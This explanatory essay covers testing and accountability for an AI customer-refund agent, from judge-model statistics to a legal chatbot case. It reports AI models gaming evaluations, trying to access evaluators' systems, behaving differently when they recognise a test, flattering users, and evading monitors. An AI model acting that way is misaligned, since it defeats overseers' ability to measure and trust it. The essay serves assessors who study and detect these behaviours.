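Staff can't easily read thousands of conversations, so companies often have a second language model mark them. Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes. Suppose the retailer's judge has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 conversations, the judge would produce these results:

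| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good conversations | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 2.1% of conversations, some 20 times the true failure rate, and only about 4% of its flags are real. Even a reasonably accurate judge can produce this result, because good conversations outnumber failures by 999 to 1 and a small error rate on them creates far more false flags than there are real failures. A retailer that took the judge's figure at face value would conclude that its agent had missed the threshold by a wide margin.

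Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test, and they correct for it with this formula:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.0208 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 0.1%. The formula is correct, but for rare failures the estimate is reliable only if specificity is known almost exactly. If the retailer entered 98% when the judge's real specificity was 97.8%, the estimate would be about 0.36%. If the real specificity was 98.2%, the estimate would be below zero. To measure specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to label about 19,000 good conversations, which is more work than reading the whole test.

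NAAIMES suggests a newer technique, prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample, and the evaluator uses the judge's average error on that sample to correct the judge's scores on everything else. This works well when failures are common, but if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 500 will usually contain no failures.

Having people read every flagged conversation is simpler. At three minutes each, the 208 flagged conversations take about ten hours to read, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. This removes the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are failures that the judge did not flag. To estimate how many there are, the retailer can test the judge on known failures from its failure list and past complaints, and count how many it flags.

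Because the judge misses some failures, the retailer also needs a larger test. If the judge catches 80% of failures, it will catch an average of only 0.8 per 1,000 trials from an agent at the threshold, so the retailer needs about 3,740 trials with no confirmed failure instead of 2,995. The 80% is an estimate. If it came from 100 known failures, the true figure could be from about 71% to 87%, and a careful retailer would use the lower end and run about 4,220 trials. Known failures may also be easier to spot than new ones, so the set used to test the judge should include subtle ones.

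Companies can avoid part of the problem by scoring with ordinary software wherever the answer follows from the records. A program can check the item, the delivery date and the return limit for each refund the agent paid. The judge is then needed only for questions that require reading text, such as whether a statement contradicts the policy. Changi General Hospital, which took part in the Singapore pilot, was using a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up. Its testers compared the extracted facts with a doctor's, then used a simple script to run those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree. They could see which step an error came from, and relied less on a model's opinion.

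### What testers managed in Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a bank's email drafter and an airport's virtual assistant. Only three used a model to direct a multi-step task, as an agent does.

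Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred is enough to find common faults, but even if 300 independent trials produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 1%, ten times the retailer's threshold. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, after a long discussion of what to test.

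The main obstacle was a lack of suitable data, which came up in 13 of the 17 cases. Historical records often lacked correct answers, and customer data raised privacy problems. The retailer would be better off than most because it has a quarter's real conversations to draw on.

Testers used language models to judge results in 13 or 14 cases (the report gives both figures) and human reviewers in about as many. Most testers who used a model as a judge also compared its scores with human scores. In the report, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, which tested two banks' applications, warns that a model may be biased when it scores a system from the same model family, though he says PwC had not seen this in its own work.

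Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,100 independent prompts. A guest article in the report, by the co-founder of a testing firm, puts the number at about 10,000, a mistake that a buyer could easily repeat. That many prompts would have about a 63% chance of triggering the failure at least once.

The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the pilot gives no evidence on how well the applications worked or whether testing improved them. It is useful as a record of what competent testers do with limited time, which is rarely enough to support a claim as strict as the retailer's.

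### Reporting the result

NIST is drafting voluntary guidance that would make results easier to compare. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, which covers choosing objectives and tests, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed at the end of March. NAAIMES based its July guidance partly on this draft.

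Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement for finding out whether an agent is consistent, whereas the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The comment also asks for reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, as well as averages. The researchers are promoting their own framework, but both requests would help the clothing brand. One failure in 4,740 trials could be a $5 overpayment or a $200 one.

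*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment of a whole system around an organisation's own aims. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) This is closer to the retailer's task than benchmarking a model on its own. The framework was also still a draft when comments closed in October.

A useful report on the refund agent would let the brand redo the arithmetic. It might read:

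> We tested release 12 on 4,300 scenarios, drawn at random from last quarter's in-scope conversations, with one run each. An automated judge flagged 86 conversations. Staff read all 86 and confirmed no wrongful refunds or false statements of policy. In a separate check, the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures. Assuming that it catches at least 71% of failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.098%. The agent failed 12 of 400 difficult cases from our failure list, which we describe in an appendix.

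The brand could dispute the 71% figure or ask who wrote the known failures, and the retailer would have a specific claim to defend, whereas "99.9% accurate in testing" gives a buyer nothing specific to question.

When the retailer later compares release 12 with release 13, it should run both on the same scenarios and calculate the difference in score on each one. Some scenarios are harder for any agent, and pairing the results removes much of that variation. If the scores of the two releases have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations and adjusts for repeated runs. The scoring method should also stay the same, since *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that rankings of agents can change with the judge or the sample of tasks.

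### Failure rates too low to test

Each tenfold cut in the threshold requires ten times as many trials. A $2,000 refund limit would require a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. This is expensive but possible. A threshold of 1 in a million would take about 3 million, equal to 25 years of customer conversations.

Safety engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. Aviation regulators in the United States aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run the system for 3 billion hours without a failure. Even with a thousand copies running continuously, that would take about 342 years.

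The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids the need for far too much testing. They found that this is also true of models that predict future reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults.

They also rejected another popular approach, having separate teams write several versions of a program that check one another. If two versions each fail once in 1,000, independently, both fail together only once in a million. But separate teams may stumble over the same difficult case, and proving that they don't would take as much testing as proving the combined failure rate directly. The same doubt applies when a retailer has a second model approve each refund, because both models might misread the same vague sentence in the returns policy.

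Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that scientifically justifiable levels of reliability are "relatively modest". In 1993, he and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if engineers know little about a system except that it has run for some period without failing, they should expect only about an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. If the refund agent completed 2,995 clean trials, the chance that the next 2,995 would also be clean would be roughly 50%. Engineers who want to claim more need other evidence, such as a simple design that they can analyse or long experience with a similar system. They have little evidence of either kind for a new release of a large language model.

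Measurement is still useful at ordinary levels. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one. He adds that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. A few weeks of testing can measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 refund conversations, but it can't establish that the system obeys the retailer's ban on revealing another customer's address, so software has to enforce that ban.

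## Why a good test result may not hold in use

The retailer's report on release 12 put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.098%, just inside the threshold of 0.1%. That bound allows for sampling error, the chance variation in which scenarios the retailer drew, but not for faults in the test. If the scenarios are unlike real conversations or the scoring rewards the wrong thing, running ten times as many trials makes the result more precise without correcting the error. Researchers use "validity" to mean how well a result supports the conclusion drawn from it.

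### Test cases unlike real use

The retailer took its scenarios from last quarter's conversations, but its claim covers April to June. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of conversations about damaged goods and in 0.03% of all others. If damaged goods come up in 5% of conversations, as they did last quarter, the overall failure rate is about 0.08% and the agent meets the threshold. If the retailer then starts selling glassware and that share rises to 20%, the failure rate rises to about 0.22%, more than twice the threshold, although the agent is unchanged.

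The simulated customers may also be too easy to serve. A model that plays a customer has all the facts and tends to state them clearly, while a real customer may forget the order number, change the subject or come back an hour later.

Tests of AI agents often leave out the people involved in real use. The website Ftrain quotes a comparison between a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and real use of Claude Code, a programming agent. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In real use, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The quoted passage acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, but METR's test had no human interaction and no real consequences, so it is a poor guide to what happens when people work with the agent.

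In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says results vary more as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. The retailer was right to test the whole agent, but it has more conditions to reproduce as a result.

An assessor can look for this problem by comparing the kinds of item, message lengths and number of turns in the test with those in recent live conversations. The retailer could also mix real and simulated transcripts and ask support staff to identify the simulated ones. If staff can do this, they will probably be able to explain how they could tell.

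The usual remedy is to report failures separately for each kind of request, then recalculate the total for the new mix. This needs enough cases of each kind, but only about 215 of the retailer's 4,300 scenarios involve damaged goods. Even with a perfect scorer and no failures, 215 trials leave an upper bound of about 1.4% on the failure rate for that group. Recalculating also can't account for kinds of request that the test left out, which the retailer can find only by checking live conversations after release.

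### Faulty or familiar test items

Besides wrong answer keys, a test can contain items the system has already seen, which can raise a poor system's score. OpenAI found both flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to compare models. Each problem describes a fault in real software. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

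For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test called a new function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
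- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI picked these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate applies only to them and not to all 500. About 82 problems had faulty tests, which is at least 16% of the full set. A model that solved everything else and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty tests could have accounted for many of the problems the leading models still seemed unable to solve.

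The audit concentrated on problems that a model had failed, so it was a good way to find tests that reject correct code but a poor way to find tests that accept bad code.

OpenAI first suspected that models had seen the answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning used a detail from the software's release notes that the problem had left out. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the material in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

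OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that one too and found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public problems, according to NeuronFeed. OpenAI competes with other companies whose models are ranked on these tests, but it published examples that anyone can check.

The refund agent could pass its test cases for a simpler reason. A developer trying to fix a failure might copy the case into the agent's instructions as an example. The agent would then handle that case well but do no better on similar ones. To check for this, the retailer could write 400 new difficult cases and test the agent on both these and the 400 from its failure list. If the agent fails 12 of the old cases and 36 of the new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be chance. If the agent's answer matches the answer key on a case where the key is wrong, that also suggests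 it was given the answer.

Fresh, private cases are the best remedy, but they cost money to write and may be harder than the old ones. Someone who doesn't know which set each case came from should therefore compare the difficulty of the two sets. Staff should check the answer key for a sample of the cases the agent passed, as well as those it failed.

### A score for something other than the claim

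In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update had passed its tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users. It also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before release. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, along with safety tests that were mostly about malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experienced staff said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want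 to hear.

OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User ratings were a poor way to catch this fault because people often enjoy flattery. The update's training had also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test counted the same kind of rating, so it measured the approval that training had encouraged. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

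A retailer could make the same mistake by relying on customer satisfaction, since an agent that paid every claim would probably get excellent ratings. An assessor can find such gaps by describing the worst system that could still get a top score, then asking which of the retailer's thresholds it would fail. It is also a warning sign when experienced staff disagree with the scores.

Even an accurate score for the system's replies may not measure how they affect people. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assessment almost everywhere measures outputs, such as test scores and refusal rates, rather than outcomes. The paper uses this to argue for a new kind of certification, but the distinction is useful without that proposal. For example, the retailer's test would pass a reply in which the agent states the return deadline correctly, even if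 the wording is so dense that a customer misunderstands it and misses the date.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. The new tests address a known fault, but catching unknown ones still depends on people noticing them and on managers being willing to delay a release because of a hunch.

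The retailer could ask two experienced support workers to read 100 random test conversations and write down anything that bothers them. A manager would have to reply in writing. The workers would almost certainly see a problem that appears in one conversation in ten, but they would probably miss one that appears in one in a thousand.

### Passing without doing the task

Scorers usually check a sign of success rather than success itself. Suppose the retailer's automated judge passes any refusal that quotes a clause of the returns policy. Developers adjust the agent's instructions until its scores improve, and the agent ends up quoting a clause in every refusal, whether or not the clause applies, without treating customers any better.

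Evaluators call it cheating when a model passes a test by exploiting a fault in it or breaking the rules of the task. The word describes the action and doesn't imply a motive.

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

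| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given: the estimate is beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

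Counting cheating as failure is cautious when a company claims that its agent does a job well, but not when it claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because it lowers the estimate of the model's ability and makes that claim easier to defend. An assessor should ask for the result under each scoring rule and see whether the conclusion changes. If 20 of the retailer's 4,300 conversations contained a refusal that relied on an irrelevant clause, its failure rate would be 0.47% with those refusals counted as false statements of policy and zero otherwise.

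Models from more than one company cheat in tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability and found that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one task that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying and eventually attempted to get into AISI's own testing systems, which triggered a security alert but caused no damage.

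Asking a system whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

AISI relies instead on an automated monitor and on people who read the logs. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated its published results. The monitor can miss attempts to cheat, so its counts are minimums. Reading logs is slow, and AISI warns that pressure to work fast may make careful checking difficult.

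The retailer's test could miss replies that wrongly satisfy the judge, because staff read only the 86 conversations it flagged and not the 4,214 it passed. The separate check on 100 known failures covers this only if some of those failures are of this kind. The retailer should also read a random sample of the passed conversations. Finding no such replies in a sample of 300 would show that they probably occur in fewer than 1% of passed conversations. That would rule out a widespread problem, but the failure rate could still be above the retailer's threshold.

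### Behaving differently in a test

A model may follow the rules more carefully when it recognises a test, in which case the result overstates how well it will behave in use. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experimental training run in which signs of test awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% in tests for covert rule-breaking. The figure comes from a research experiment, so it isn't a rate for AI products in general. The researchers also found that believing they were in a test made models break rules covertly less often.

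Counting how often a model says it suspects a test is becoming less informative. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that the model voiced such suspicions less often than its predecessor. But other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A low count could therefore mean that the model rarely notices tests, or that it notices them and doesn't say so. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, and reasoning about the test environment.

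This could greatly affect the refund agent's result. Suppose the agent recognised 80% of the 4,300 scenarios as tests and made no mistakes in them for that reason. Only the other 860 would be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound would rise to about 0.35%, even with a perfect scorer. This assumption is pessimistic, because many of the agent's likely mistakes, such as checking the wrong order, come from misunderstanding, which recognising a test would not necessarily prevent. Test recognition is a bigger problem for results on honesty and obedience, where the model may be able to do the right thing and still not do it.

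A model can recognise a test without having a hidden plan. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for long-term goals.

To check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the retailer could run the same scenarios twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic names, order histories and timing. If the agent keeps to the rules more often in the first version, the retailer should not rely on results from obvious tests. If there is no difference, the agent may have recognised both versions or neither. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but nobody can be sure that a test is realistic enough to go unrecognised.

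### How much testing before release can show

Some people conclude that testing before release can no longer be the main way to hold developers to account. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that METR considers capability tests alone no longer enough for this, and they link this view to models' ability to recognise when they are being tested.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent some harms. By then, someone could have stolen a powerful model, an employee could have misused it, or the model could have pursued unintended goals during training or internal use. METR therefore recommends earlier testing, better security, internal monitoring and more disclosure. It also says that testing before release is probably necessary and that developers should not stop doing it.

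The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fits this argument, since OpenAI's models carried it out during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes.

By June 2026, METR had added a reason closer to test awareness. GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable behaviours were fairly easy to see. If a later model showed far fewer, METR would want to know whether its behaviour had improved or training had taught it to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for such risks than judging one model at its release.

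But METR's work also shows that an imperfect test can still be useful. Although METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it concluded from other test scores that OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. The failed measurement also revealed how often the model cheated, which matters to anyone planning to use it. METR has continued to test individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

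A conclusion can also be right when the evidence for it is weak. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The models had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, as METR notes. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Waiting for evidence from after release is reasonable only when a mistake would be small enough to correct.

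Time also limits what a test can show. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, they often need at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and readers of such a result need to know what the testers left out.

Failures generally deserve more weight than passes. If the agent issues a wrongful refund in a realistic test, and someone has checked the answer key and read the log, that proves the agent can make that mistake. A pass, however, is evidence only about similar cases under similar conditions.

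METR's objection about timing is weak for the refund agent, because the agent can't pay anyone before the retailer switches it on. Most of its mistakes would cost $200 or less, and the retailer could find many of them within weeks. The clothing brand can reasonably accept a sound test as enough reason to let the agent start work, if the retailer then checks the failure rate in real conversations.

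## Deciding who answers for a failure

An agent that only just meets the retailer's threshold will still fail nearly 10 times a month, on average. Someone has to deal with each of those failures, and the usual word for this is accountability. People use the word for three different things:

- having to explain what happened to someone who is entitled to ask
- having the power to correct it, by reversing a decision, changing the system or switching it off
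- having to pay for the harm

A company can explain a failure and promise to correct it without compensating the person affected, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. In this small-claims case, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked flights in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused to refund the difference in fare.

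The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate. The same party often has both, but an insurer can pay for a mistake without explaining it, and a support worker who explains a mistake may have no power to correct it.

An explanation also has to go to somebody. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's term "forum" for the people who can question the accountable party, judge the answers and perhaps impose a penalty. It says that any arrangement has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. At the retailer, a customer-service manager might answer to a customer for one wrong reply, while a director answers to the clothing brand for the quarter's failure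 rate.

### Why AI systems blur the answer

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. In a 2022 paper, Cooper, Nissenbaum and their co-authors found that machine learning has made these barriers worse.

Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability "many hands". Different people choose a model's training data, define its task, train it, select the best version and monitor it in use, and they may work for different companies. A business that builds on another firm's model adds its own staff to the chain. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless describe tracing a harm through this chain as a solvable technical problem.

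Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. This excuse seems more plausible for machine learning because every statistical model makes some errors. In the paper's example, engineers show that a system detects tumours with 94% accuracy, then treat each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. But people chose to accept that error rate, just as people chose the refund agent's threshold. If the agent fails in 8 conversations in a month, the retailer can tell the clothing brand that this is within the threshold, but that is not an adequate response to the eight customers.

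People can also blame the computer itself, with phrases such as "the system decided". Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong rights over their software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Some also refuse to let independent auditors examine it, on the grounds that it is a trade secret.

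### The human reviewer

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve that should have closed stayed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. However, the control room had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the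 indirect one they relied on was wrong. The managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but had kept the reactor running.

This is a study of well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. But the employee who approves refunds above $200 is in a similar position. With 300 requests in an eight-hour day, the employee has 96 seconds for each one. If a proper check of the order takes four minutes, the day's requests need 20 hours of work, or two and a half employees. After a bad payment, the log would show that the employee had approved it, and the retailer could blame the employee for missing a check that there was no time to do.

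Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough time, can see the underlying records, and can reject a request without a manager's approval. The retailer can measure whether review works by inserting false requests, as the failure table suggested. If it inserts 20 in a month and the reviewer rejects 6, the review catches about 30% of them, though with so few requests the true figure could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The retailer should then check the reviewer's workload and the review screen before it examines the reviewer's performance.

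### One name for each decision

A responsibility matrix helps prevent both gaps in responsibility and unfair blame. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes one in an assurance framework from Carnegie Mellon University. The rows are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. Deployers here are the staff who pilot and install a system, not the organisation that uses it. The columns are stages, from deciding what the system is for, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. Each cell is for recording how far a group is involved at that stage, and the researchers left the cells blank because the answers differ from one system to another.

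Involvement is too vague for assigning accountability, since several groups can be involved in the same stage. The retailer could turn the stages into decisions and give each decision to one person:

| Stage | Decision | Who answers for it | Authority needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether an agent should pay refunds, and up to what limit | Operations director | To refuse the project or lower the limit | Expected savings, losses and harm to customers |
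| Data | Which policy text and product records the agent uses | Returns manager | To block a release that uses the wrong text | Every change in policy, including other brands' terms |
| Model | Which model, instructions and tools to use | Product owner | To reject an update | The provider's notices and the results of tests |
| Testing | Whether the agent has met its thresholds | Head of quality | To fail a release | Full logs, including failures |
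| Release | Whether to accept the residual risk | Operations director | To delay the launch | The test report and any open doubts |
| Correction | Whether to reverse a decision and compensate a customer | Customer-service manager | To pay up to $500 without asking | The conversation and the order record |
| Shutdown | Whether to suspend the refund tool | Duty manager on each shift | To suspend it at once | Refund totals and complaints, hour by hour |

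The product owner is the employee in charge of the agent day to day. One person can answer for several decisions, as the operations director does here. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two systems, one for labelling business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, and people took on several roles in those too. But no decision should have two owners, because each could reasonably assume that the other was dealing with it.

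The same two trials show why the chart needs more than names. Both projects lost knowledge when staff left, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. One of its users wanted to know what effect it was having on people but had no way to find out. So the chart needs a date and a handover procedure, and each owner needs to receive the information in the last column regularly. An assessor can check whether the company follows the chart by asking each person on it separately who would deal with a particular failure, and seeing whether their answers agree.

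Experts interviewed for the research suggested adding "integrators" for companies that use someone else's model. An integrator connects the model to a customer's records and tools. The retailer should name a contact at each outside firm but keep one of its own employees answerable for every decision, because a supplier cannot suspend the refund tool on the retailer's behalf.

### Records that link an action to its cause

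Nobody can explain a failure without a record of what the system was at that moment. Suppose that in May 2027 the sale-item mistake from the retailer's failure register happens again: the agent tells a customer that she has 30 days, not 14, to return a $120 jacket, and the warehouse refuses her return. The retailer would need to find something like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Number 48213, 11 May 2027, 14:06 |
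| Version | Release 12, with the exact model version, settings, instructions and policy text |
| What the agent looked up | The jacket's return limit: the field was empty |
| What the agent did | Told the customer that she had 30 days |
| Permission | Could read the product catalogue and this customer's orders |
| Human involvement | A reviewer read the transcript on 12 May and passed it |

For a refund, the record should also include the amount, the limit in force and the name of anyone who approved the payment. The software around the agent should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to change them. Asking the agent why it said 30 days is a poor substitute, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that is unrelated to the cause.

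The retailer also has to decide how long to keep the records. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal gave its decision 15 months later. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have had no record of the conversation, unless it had saved a copy when the complaint arrived. But in many places, privacy law bars a company from keeping personal data for longer than it needs. One compromise is to delete most conversations on schedule and keep any that a customer has disputed.

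### One false statement, five parties

Suppose the retailer had hired an integrator to load the product catalogue, and the integrator loaded the clothing brand's sale items, including the jacket, without their return limits. When the agent looked up the jacket, it got an empty field and no error message, and gave the general limit instead.

| Party | Part in the failure | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
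| Model provider | Its model gave a plausible answer when the information was missing | Later versions of the model, but not this customer's problem |
| Integrator | Left out the limits and built a lookup that gave no error | The missing entries and the lookup |
| Retailer | Put the agent in front of customers, and its warehouse refused the return | The refusal: it can accept the jacket and refund $120 |
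| Product owner | Approved a release with no rule for empty fields | The instructions: the agent can pass such questions to a person |
| Reviewer | Passed the transcript | Very little: the screen did not show the jacket's limit |

All five contributed to the failure, but their responsibilities differ. The retailer should pay the customer without making her wait while it argues with the integrator, because it made the offer through its own site and can put things right the same day. The product owner should explain the failure and fix the instructions. The integrator should supply the missing limits, and may owe the retailer money under their contract. The reviewer can report what was on the screen but could not reasonably have caught the mistake, because the return limit wasn't shown. Whoever designed the review should answer for that omission.

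Good records also help customers who never complained. The retailer can search its logs for the same empty field. If it finds 60 more conversations in which the agent gave the wrong limit, it can write to those customers before they lose any money.

The search would also affect the retailer's main claim. From April to June, there were 61 false statements in 30,000 conversations, a failure rate of 0.2%, which is twice the threshold. A test on the previous quarter's conversations could not have revealed this if the integrator loaded the catalogue afterwards.

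### Who pays in law

The customer's legal position depends on where she lives and what she can prove. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which under Canadian law requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found all five and awarded C$650.88 in damages, bringing the total to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

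Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", rejected the argument, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

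The retailer in the example could expect the same reply if it pointed to its published returns policy, but it should be careful about reading more into the case. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Hedley (2024) calls the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, reads it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

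The tribunal also did not say how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, because Air Canada gave it no information about the chatbot. In a similar case, a company with good test records might be able to show that it had been careful, but the same records could also count against it. For example, the retailer's own trials found 3 wrong answers in 150 questions about sale items, so the retailer would have to show what it did next.

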